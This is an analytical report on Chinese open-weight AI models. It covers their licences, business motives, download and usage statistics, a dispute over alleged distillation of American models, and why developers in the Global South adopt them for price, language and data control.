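# Chinese open-weight AI models and what a development pause would cost China

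## Open-weight models and China's turn to them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model with published weights, the numbers set during training, which anyone may download, run and modify. Since early 2025 Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu have released most of the strongest open-weight models. The leading American companies sell access to their best models without publishing the weights. Developers in many countries now build on the Chinese models, and the Chinese government presents them as a benefit to poorer countries.

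Releasing open weights matters for proposals to pause frontier AI, under which governments would agree to stop work on models at or beyond the highest capability reached so far. Such an agreement could limit only training, which would let Chinese companies keep publishing the models they already had. If it also stopped the release of new weights, China would lose a way to spread its technology to foreign companies and governments, in addition to any capability it lost. How much that loss would matter to China depends on who uses the models, whether their use gives Beijing political influence or a say in technical standards, and how Beijing ranks those gains against capability.

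### What a download contains

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that computes with them. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they end up storing most of what it has learned. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send requests through an app or an API, which lets other software use the model remotely. The developer receives everything the customer sends, and can raise the price, replace the model or cut the customer off.

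Someone who holds the weights does not depend on the developer in this way. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) explains that users can run an open-weight model outside the developer's app or API, adapt it to new purposes and keep control of their own data. For example, a bank can run it on machines with no internet connection, and a university can train it further on a local language and publish the result, which counts as a derivative of the original.

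Open-source software gives its users more than open weights do. A programmer can read the source code, find the line that causes a fault and change it. Nobody can read a file of weights that way, and most releases leave out the training data, so a downloader cannot check what the model learned from or rebuild it. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that organisations should be cautious with models whose origins they cannot fully examine. Chinese officials and companies still usually say "open source", though People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that for AI models the phrase mostly means open weights.

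Hardware sets another limit. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Moonshot used a compact format for an earlier model, storing each weight in four bits. In that format, K3.1 Pro's weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory. The model has a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only about 104 billion of the weights take part in each computation. This saves processing time, but the machine must still store all the weights. Few users can run such a model themselves, so most will use it through a company that hosts it. Smaller models can run on ordinary computers. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion weights, suits a reasonably good laptop.

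Chinese developers have loosened the licences that set what downloaders may legally do with their models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Alibaba restricted two sizes of its 2024 model Qwen 2.5 to research, and that DeepSeek at first limited the redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model. In 2025 DeepSeek chose the MIT licence for R1 and Alibaba chose Apache 2.0 for Qwen3, both standard software licences that allow almost any use. The one condition Moonshot added to its Kimi K2 licence is that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model.

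A company cannot take back an open-weight release, because deleting the download page does not affect people who already have the files. Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that once others have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went. A pause could therefore stop new releases but not withdraw old ones. The operator of a closed model can correct a dangerous flaw on its own servers after launch, but a company that publishes weights has to deal with it before release. Moonshot, for example, cut hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

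### From Qwen to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Many Chinese labs started by building on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta. Alibaba introduced its own Qwen models in April 2023. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 100 open-weight models that Alibaba released in 2024 from the Qwen 2.5 family alone. Alibaba was unusual in its embrace of open models. At the end of 2024, the Chinese industry still centred on closed models, and open ones were mostly confined to researchers and niche uses, according to *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026), a history by Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models.

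DeepSeek, a startup that grew out of a hedge fund, changed that on 20 January 2025 when it released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Investors had not expected a Chinese lab to come so close to the American leaders with so few chips, and the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history. Although R1 was not the best model for every purpose, users adopted it because it was free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. DeepSeek had also described its training methods, so other teams could add similar reasoning to their own models without starting over.

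Several Chinese competitors then changed course. Baidu's chief executive had been one of the country's loudest advocates of closed models, yet in June 2025 the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Its releases on Hugging Face rose from none in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-4.5.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had argued the opposite in March 2024. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes him as saying that a company with a leading model would very likely be irrational to give it away, and that "it's the laggards who might do that instead". After K2, Yang called openness a mixture of belief and market tactics. But his earlier remark implies that a Chinese company that caught up might close its models again.

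Moonshot has since come close to catching up. It launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. On Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3.1 Pro, the same model after much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), went on sale on 23 October. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release on 5 November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points in October, compared with 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had ever ranked so high against closed models.

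### Why the companies release

In ChinaTalk's interview *The Z.ai Playbook*, Zixuan Li, a product director at Zhipu, explained why the company switched to open models. Zhipu's flagship model was closed in 2024. The company then learned from R1 that a developer could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API and from partnerships. Li said a company needs to expand the market first and then take a share of it.

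Li's other reason was that American companies distrust Chinese APIs. They want their data stored in the United States and will not send it to a Chinese API, so a closed Zhipu model would have had almost no American users. Open weights let those companies run the model on their own chips or rent it from an American host. Nathan Lambert, one of the interviewers, said that his research institute would not let him sign up for a Chinese API, though he uses the outputs of several Chinese models in training. When an American host serves the model, however, the host collects the fee instead of Zhipu.

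The shortage of chips also pushes China toward open-weight models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of US computing power, which leaves it two years behind. The figure comes from a leaked transcript that Bloomberg could not verify, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* adds that Liang has not confirmed the recording. Spending figures suggest a smaller but still very large gap. The four biggest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025 and their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion, a ratio of about nine to one, compared with the twenty to one implied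 by Liang's estimate.

A shortage of computing capacity can make it attractive for a company to publish its model's weights. Within three days of the launch of Moonshot's K3, demand had exhausted the company's capacity and it stopped accepting new subscribers. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets such a company use capacity that others have already built, because outside hosts can serve the customers it has to turn away.

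Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that the chip shortage is the main cause. They point out that Alibaba, which has the largest cloud business in China, has released more models than anyone, that startups with fewer chips often tried to stay closed, and that Meta published Llama although it faced no export controls. They also cite reports of idle data centres in China. This is a fair objection to any explanation based on chips alone, but it fits Moonshot badly, and ByteDance, another rich company with plenty of computing power, has kept its models closed. Jin and colleagues looked for an effect of US policy on programmers' behaviour. Around major American policy events, weekly copying of Chinese-linked language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub rose by 0.143 copies per project, against 0.012 for US-linked projects. That is a correlation, and it concerns programmers' interest in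 open tools rather than a company's decision to publish its best model. The shortage probably matters most to startups that have more demand than they can serve.

Li told ChinaTalk that Chinese technology media follow what prominent Americans say about models, and that Chinese business customers pay attention to a company's standing abroad, so recognition in the United States helps sales at home. It also helps with staff. In a 2024 interview Liang described open source as more a cultural than a commercial matter, and as a way to earn respect. According to extracts from the leaked transcript in kuber.studio's *DeepSeek's Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, he added that openness and low prices give employees a sense of accomplishment and hold the organisation together. Free weights have not deterred investors. DeepSeek's first funding round, which closed in June 2026, raised $7 billion from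 investors including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state AI fund. During the round, Liang promised at least some investors that the company would keep developing open models.

The companies still need revenue, and most of it comes from services sold around their free models. DeepSeek earns nothing when a business installs R1 on its own servers, so ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* infers that the company's paying business customers must be buying API access. DeepSeek calculated in February 2025 that its API brought in about $562,000 on an average day. Zhipu sells a coding subscription. When customers ask why they should pay for something they could run themselves, Li points to faster service and extra tools such as search. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends to K3.1 Pro and $10 per million that the model returns. A faster version costs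 about twice as much.

Alibaba can be more generous than any of them because developers who start with a free Qwen model may go on to rent Alibaba's computers. Its cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of that growth to such developers. They also see a competitive motive, since a free model that is good enough for most work limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. Meinhardt and colleagues judged in December 2025 that the long-term prospects of these strategies were uncertain. API sellers without a cloud business are most at risk from other companies hosting their models more cheaply.

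### What the companies keep back

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Li believes that ByteDance dominates the sale of API access inside China. If so, that may be enough to explain the decision, because a company that already has the customers gains less from giving its model away.

Alibaba has released the weights of most Qwen models but sells Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Cheung and Wang report that Chinese media described a dispute inside the company in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and management cared more about API revenue. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, Zhou Jingren. Alibaba continued to publish smaller models, including Qwen 3.8 27B in August.

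Even the companies most committed to openness now tend to sell access to a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights almost two weeks after launching the model. In August 2026 DeepSeek offered an updated V4 Pro only through its API, and Willison could not establish whether the weights would follow. In late November, according to Willison, Zhipu launched GLM 5.4 and said it would publish the weights after "necessary safety hardening". The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports, from the same leaked transcript, that Liang has told investors DeepSeek is likely to keep its most advanced models open. That is a statement of intent, and an MIT licence does not oblige DeepSeek to publish its next model.

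### The distillation dispute

American companies and officials say that the Chinese labs owe part of their progress to distilling American models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs routinely do this with their own models, and DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller versions. The Americans object that Chinese labs do it covertly and on a large scale with models whose owners forbid it. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025. Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, in February 2026, and Google DeepMind has reported similar attempts. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection.

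Kratsios referred to government information without publishing it. The public evidence that Kotasthane and colleagues collect is suggestive. K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, but this proves little alone because a model could pick up the name from conversations posted online. One study found that Kimi K2's use of software tools resembles Claude Sonnet 4.5's more closely than some of Anthropic's own models resemble each other, which is harder to explain by accident.

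Brookings accepts that distillation may help explain how Chinese labs come so close to American ones with less computing power, but considers it only a partial explanation. Distillation has limits, and the Chinese labs' technical reports contain innovations that American AI leaders have recognised. DeepSeek's V3.2, for instance, uses "sparse attention", in which the model compares each word with only a selection of the earlier text and so needs less computation for long documents. Outsiders can study and reuse such methods, which makes them easier to trust than a benchmark score. Neither side has shown how much of any model's capability came from distillation. This would matter in a pause, because a lab that relied heavily on American models would slow down once those models stopped improving.

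## How widely Chinese open models are used

Nobody knows how many people use open-weight models, because developers receive no usage data from copies run on private machines. Researchers count four observable things: downloads, published derivatives, the text that passes through a service called OpenRouter, and scientific papers that describe work with the models. Overall, Chinese models lead other open models on all four, but open models as a group still appear to account for much less of the world's AI use than closed American services.

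### Downloads from Hugging Face

Hugging Face publishes a download count for each model on its site. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses these counts to track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT appeared. It excludes image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and similar tasks. Hugging Face supplied monthly figures for six leading developers from November 2023 to July 2025, and Lambert and Brand collected the totals daily after that. They assigned each model to the country where its developer is headquartered.

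In March 2025 Chinese models had 97 million cumulative downloads and American models had 177 million. The Chinese total passed the American one in late July 2025. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Qwen alone had 942 million, about 82% of the Chinese total and almost twice as many as Meta's Llama.

Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or a program requests a model's files. Many software teams run automatic tests that download a small model again each time someone changes the code, and every test adds to the count. A bank that copies a model to its own servers may add only one download however many customers it serves, and cloud companies also keep their own copies. The counts leave out downloads from other websites, including China's ModelScope. Automatic tests therefore inflate the figures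 for Qwen's many small models, while the omission of ModelScope lowers the figures for Chinese models.

Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from the download figures up to July 2025 but not from the later ones, so part of the acceleration since then may come from the change of method. Chinese models took the lead within weeks of that change. However, derivatives and OpenRouter traffic moved the same way over the same period, so the reversal is probably real. The paper also gives two totals for the downloads it covers, 2.04 billion and "over 3 billion", and only the lower one matches the sum of the regional figures.

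Raw totals favour small models and models that have been available for a long time. To correct for this, Lambert and Brand devised a Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads model m has t days after its release. C₁₀ is the number that the tenth most popular model in the same size class, b, had at the same age. A score of 1 means the two numbers are equal.

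Some American models do very well on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from 2025, scored 20 after 180 days. DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7 stayed below 1 for as long as Lambert and Brand followed them. Other Chinese models did much better: GLM-5 scored 7.4 after 90 days and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 9.6. The Chinese lead among large open models therefore seems partly due to how few large ones American companies publish, not just to users' preferences.

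### Why one study finds 17% and another 41%

Estimates of China's share of downloads differ widely. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) put it at 17.1% for the year to August 2025, just ahead of America's 15.8%. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) put it at 41%. A summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, *China is winning the open source AI race*, gives the American share as 36.5% and the period as February 2025 to February 2026. Four Hugging Face researchers worked on both the paper and the report, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a disagreement about the facts. Differences in period, sample and how derivatives are credited can explain it.

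The two periods overlap by only about six months. The earlier period began well before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and ended before most of the growth in downloads of Chinese models. In Lambert and Brand's series, more than 90% of all downloads of Chinese models since 2023 came in the year to March 2026.

Longpre and colleagues also counted downloads differently. They covered 851,000 models of every type, including image and speech models, and counted each user at most once a day for each model. They counted only models less than a year old, to exclude old models that automatic systems routinely download. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, applied the same age limit to Hugging Face's public counts, which include repeat downloads, and found a far higher Chinese share. Some users download a model again each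 time they need it, and Praas and colleagues note that others do so to push up its count.

How a study credits derivatives probably matters most. In Longpre and colleagues' figures, 33.8% of downloads went to models from unaffiliated individuals and 23.8% to models from international or online groups, which together leaves 57.6% of downloads with no country attached. Many of these uploaders repackage other developers' models. If a volunteer group compresses a Qwen model, the 17.1% figure excludes downloads of the compressed copy because they are credited to the group. The researchers also have a method that traces a derivative to its base model and credits the original developer, but they use it for other charts.

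Hugging Face does not explain how it calculated the 41%. Chinese and American shares of 41% and 36.5% leave only 22.5% for everyone else, far less than the 57.6% of downloads that had no country in the earlier study. Hugging Face must therefore have either excluded many downloads without a country or credited them to the developers of the base models. Excluding those downloads from Longpre and colleagues' figures raises China's share from 17.1% to 40% and the American share to 37%. These results match the spring report partly by luck, since the periods differ, but they show that the treatment of downloads without a country greatly affects each country's share.

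Based on Lambert and Brand's totals, Chinese models accounted for about 1.05 billion of the 1.70 billion downloads added between March 2025 and March 2026, or 62%. This share is the highest of the estimates because their data include only language models from China, the United States and Europe.

| Source | Period | Chinese share | Models covered | Repeat downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | All types, less than a year old | At most one per user per day |
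| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | Not explained | Not explained |
| Praas and colleagues | 2025 | Over 45% | Most popular models, up to a year after release | Included |
| Lambert and Brand | March 2025 to March 2026 | About 62% | About 1,500 language models | Included |

The lowest figure is a fair estimate of the share of activity on the site that involves files Chinese organisations uploaded themselves. It understates the share of models people run that originated in China, for which around 40% is a better estimate.

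### Qwen's 3 billion downloads

In August 2026 Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads, but news reports disagreed about the period this covered. Bloomberg's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) said the downloads came in the past six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article that the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT republished, described the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. It put downloads from Hugging Face alone in 2026 at 2.045 billion.

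The figure of 3 billion Qwen downloads fits the other evidence better as a cumulative total than as a six-month count. Lambert and Brand count 942 million downloads up to March 2026, including 154 million from February, so the total at the end of 2025 must have been below 800 million. Adding the 2.045 billion from 2026 gives at most 2.8 billion on Hugging Face, and ModelScope and other sites could easily account for the rest. If Qwen had reached 3 billion in six months, those other sites would have needed about a billion downloads in that time, and the cumulative total would be well above the number Alibaba advertised.

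Both articles compare Qwen's downloads with Google's 418 million and Meta's 227 million. Those two figures cover Hugging Face in 2026, so the comparable figure for Qwen is 2.045 billion, which is still almost five times Google's.

### Small and old models

Most downloads are of older, smaller models. Hugging Face published another report in August 2026, covering activity from January to July. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, none of the 25 most downloaded models in that period came out in 2026. Only one was also among the 25 most "liked" models, and users tend to give likes to prominent new releases. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), an automated summary of the same report, adds that 13 of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022.

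One of the most popular models is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model that search software uses to find related passages. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, about three-quarters as many as the entire Qwen family, but only 5,156 likes. Much of this traffic comes from programs that load the model automatically. Similarly, Longpre and colleagues report that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads an old model, OPT-125M, during its own tests, although hardly anyone uses it for anything else.

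Models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion for about 1%. theCUBE Research notes that these shares cover only models that declare their size. Embedding models account for part of the gap between small and large models. Lambert and Brand, who excluded them, still found that models with fewer than 10 billion weights had about 75% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues, who removed repeat downloads, found that the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights. The mean was 20.8 billion, because a minority of users downloaded very large models.

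Small models also have more downloads because developers publish more of them. Hugging Face cites data from Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric that correct for this by including only the ten most popular models in each size class. Among those, the typical model with 1 to 9 billion weights had only about four times as many downloads as the typical model with more than 100 billion.

Qwen's large download count is therefore mostly evidence that small Qwen models have become ordinary parts of other software. They run on laptops, in test systems and in programs that sort or extract text. Moonshot, which publishes almost no small models, had about 1/55 as many downloads as Qwen in the first seven months of 2026. K3 and its predecessors could still have had many users, since one copy on a hosting company's servers can answer requests from thousands of customers.

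Hugging Face's spring report cites research in which engagement with an open model lasted about six weeks on average. But once a small model works inside a product, the product's owner may have little reason to replace it, so users might be slow to notice a halt to new releases.

### Derivatives

Publishing a derivative takes more commitment than downloading a model, since the developer has to modify the original and share the result. Lambert and Brand identified derivatives by the Hugging Face tag that names the parent model. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only convert a model to run on personal computers. China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, and Qwen alone had 69%. Europe's share fell to 4% from a peak of 58%, when developers were building on models from the French company Mistral.

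Hugging Face uses a broader definition. In the spring it counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. By August the first figure had reached 151,448, 2.6 times Meta's total, according to a passage from the summer report that Constellation Research quotes. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of the year, so the growth did not depend on individual launches. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives.

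Many of these derivatives involve little new work. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, of which Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54. If Hugging Face's total includes them all, almost a fifth of Qwen's derivatives are only format conversions. Also, 85.6% of models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. These counts don't include the versions that companies adapt for themselves and never publish.

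Most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese models, according to the August report, as relayed by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). Some had further training, while others were compressed or converted to suit particular chips. The chipmaker AMD uploaded many converted models, which partly serve to demonstrate its hardware. The few original American models of this size were mainly Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series, Arcee AI's Trinity-Large and Inkling, a model with 952 billion weights from the startup Thinking Machines Lab.

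### Traffic through OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets software send requests to many companies' models, open and closed, through a single API. It records how many tokens each model processes, which is a more direct measure of use than download counts. Lambert and Brand obtained figures for the ten open models with the most traffic each month. Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

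This share covers only traffic to the ten leading open models, not all AI use. It understates the use of models from companies whose customers are spread over many versions. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August because no Llama model was still in the top ten, though some people may still have been using Llama.

Customers on OpenRouter switch models quickly. DeepSeek's share of the tokens processed fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026. Over the same period, the electronics company Xiaomi rose from zero to 27.2% with a model it released only in December. A high share on OpenRouter is therefore weak evidence of lasting dependence on any one Chinese company, though so far customers who left one Chinese model have mostly moved to another.

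In July 2026 Long Yue reported for Wallstreetcn that the six most popular models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese companies, including Tencent, Xiaomi and DeepSeek. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. The ranking includes closed models, which makes the result more impressive than a lead among open models alone. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical. The investor Tunguz (2026) describes them as developers who can compare prices and performance daily and switch models at will, so they have the most to gain from a cheap model. Companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic do not appear in the data. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter for their study because its range of models and users was too limited and it favours models that have no API elsewhere.

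### Comparison with closed American services

Hugging Face's figures exclude closed services such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their users don't download weights. According to the AI Wire, Hugging Face warned in August that activity on its site does not measure API use, private installations or overall market share.

Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2025 paper by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which estimates that closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. If Chinese models had 70% of open-model use, as they did among OpenRouter's leading open models, they would have handled about a seventh of all use. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different sources. On Nagle and Yue's figures, open models earned about a fifth as much as closed ones for the same amount of use.

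The open share has probably grown since then. Long Yue reports that in June 2026 open models handled nearly a third of AI requests on Vercel, a platform for building and hosting web apps. That same month, analysts at the bank UBS found that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending. One way to do this is to send simple tasks to cheap models, including Chinese open ones, and keep expensive models for difficult reasoning and important code. This can save a lot of money, since prices for Anthropic's models alone ranged from $5 to $50 per million tokens of output. If the practice spreads, open models could take over a large share of routine requests while closed ones keep much of the revenue.

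### Use in scientific papers

Scientific papers show which models researchers chose for their work. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models. Because names such as "Gemini" and "Solar" have other meanings, Dunivin trained one classifier to check that ambiguous names referred to a model, and a second to separate papers whose authors had used the model from those that only mentioned it. The second classifier agreed with its reference labels 89% of the time. DeepSeek's V4-Flash wrote those labels after Dunivin checked its judgement against human-labelled passages. A third classifier removed statements in which authors disclosed using AI to write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

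Dunivin divided the papers into those that used one model family and those that used several. Authors who compare models often include all the well-known ones, but those who use a single family have to choose. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT family appeared in 80.9% of the single-family papers. By the first half of 2026 its share had fallen to 44.2%, while Qwen had reached 22.0%, Llama 8.6%, DeepSeek 3.0% and Moonshot's Kimi 0.1%. In the papers that used several families, Qwen was almost as common as GPT, at 62.1% compared with 64.6%.

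Papers are a small and unusual part of AI use. Researchers need to be able to rerun experiments later, which is easier with weights they can keep, and they may care less than companies do about speed or customer support. Papers also appear months after their authors choose a model. Still, this evidence avoids the problem of automatic downloads and can be used to compare a closed American model family with an open Chinese one on the same scale.

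Dunivin's paper also shows where users are, whereas the download statistics sort models only by the developer's country. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote 24.8% of the 2026 papers in its single-family sample but accounted for 44.0% of the growth in open-weight use since 2023. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. In the second group, 18.5% of papers, about twice as many, used an open-weight model from elsewhere. Hugging Face also found that models tend to be most popular in the region that produced them. Some of the growth in Chinese models' global totals must therefore come from users in China.

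## Why developers and governments in the Global South choose them

A start-up in Nairobi or a ministry in Jakarta can pay for a closed American language model or use an open-weight one, either on its own machines or through a hosting company that charges by the token. Price matters a lot in the Global South (the developing and emerging economies of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East). Christian Guntur Lebang of Lab45, a Jakarta think tank, told The Wire China that Indonesian developers consider Anthropic's Claude the better model but "will always pick the cheapest one".

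Adopters also want a model that handles local languages, keeps data in the country and stays available if relations with a foreign government worsen. An open-weight model from any country can meet those needs, but adopters favour Chinese ones because of their price and the shortage of large American alternatives.

### Price

A company whose customer-service system sends a model 1 billion tokens a month and receives 200 million back would pay $16,000 a month at the prices listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash under the MIT licence in September. Franzen (2026) reported its off-peak prices in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* as $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, so the same work would cost $270.

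The older V4 Flash is even cheaper because other companies can host it and compete on price. The hosting company Doubleword charges $0.09 and $0.18. On OpenRouter, the prices on 4 December were $0.045 and $0.27, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026).

| Model and seller | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
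| Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic | $8 | $40 | $16,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | $2 | $10 | $4,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April version), OpenRouter | $0.89 | $1.51 | $1,191 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek, peak hours | $0.30 | $1.20 | $540 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $270 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Doubleword | $0.09 | $0.18 | $126 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenRouter | $0.045 | $0.27 | $99 |

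These bills leave out discounts for text that a customer sends repeatedly. The gap between the top and bottom of the table exaggerates the saving for most buyers, since few would use Fable for customer service, and Anthropic recommends its cheaper Opus 5.5 for everyday work. In June, Anthropic's cheapest model cost $5 per million tokens of output, about eight times V4.1 Flash's off-peak price. K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model in the table closest to Fable in capability, costs a quarter as much as Fable.

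Location also affects the bill. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* sets peak hours at 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays. Those hours cover most of the working day in Jakarta, so an Indonesian company would often pay the double rate, but they fall at night in São Paulo.

DeepSeek raised its prices for V4 Flash from $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output to $0.22 and $0.66 off-peak for the July version. But a customer who objects can buy the same model from Doubleword for less than a third of DeepSeek's output price, an option Claude's customers don't have. The drawback is that open-market prices are unpredictable. On OpenRouter, the input price of V4 Flash almost tripled on 3 December and fell back the next day.

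Running the model oneself is rarely the cheapest option at this volume, so organisations that do so usually need another reason. For illustration, a $20,000 machine that can handle the company's requests would pay for itself in under six weeks compared with Fable, but would take more than six years compared with V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices. These estimates ignore electricity and staff.

### Local languages and the freedom to modify

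Adapting an open-weight model to local languages costs a fraction of what a new frontier model would, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Taiwan, for example, spent $7.4 million on its TAIDE models, which adapt Llama to traditional Chinese, according to a table of national models in Lawfare.

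Adopters can also get open weights from American companies. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Chile's Latam-GPT all build on Meta's Llama. Chinese companies have an advantage, though, with customers who want a large model. Tze Jin Shee, a machine-learning specialist at the Malaysian consultancy Entermind AI, told The Wire China that Western companies offered no open model of the size Entermind's clients want. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, compared with 31 billion for Google's Gemma 4. The comparison with Gemma overstates the shortage, since Thinking Machines' Inkling is far larger, but there are few other large American open models.

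Some developers prefer how a Chinese model writes. Alteredverse, a Singapore start-up, makes virtual worlds with AI characters. Its engineers write software with Anthropic's Claude Code but use Qwen for the characters. They find that Qwen gives the characters more personality than Meta's open models do. Alvin Yap, the company's chief executive, estimated that half of Singapore's AI developers test both Chinese and Western models and the other half use only Western ones.

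Newer licences give adopters somewhat less freedom. Moonshot requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement before they offer Kimi K3 (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has written a licence meant to give it a share of the proceeds from particularly profitable uses. Neither condition is likely to affect a ministry or small start-up that runs a model for its own purposes, but Moonshot's could leave fewer companies competing to host K3 cheaply.

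### Keeping data in the country

In a 2025 Linux Foundation survey, 72% of answers cited control over data as a reason for interest in "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run and govern without depending on a foreign provider. This was the most common reason, just ahead of national security at 69%. One worry is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel US companies to hand over data they store abroad. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that mistrust of American data rules is pushing medium-sized powers toward domestic computing and open models. Foreign providers may also store the data they receive. Anthropic, for example, keeps data sent to its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

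Lawrence Nderu, a computing researcher at Kenya's Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology, sees local control as the main attraction of Chinese open-weight models. In China Daily's *Chinese AI gains ground in Africa* (2026), he said African teams could host the models locally, protect sensitive data and adapt them to African priorities. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in promoting Chinese AI, but Nderu is right about what open-weight models allow.

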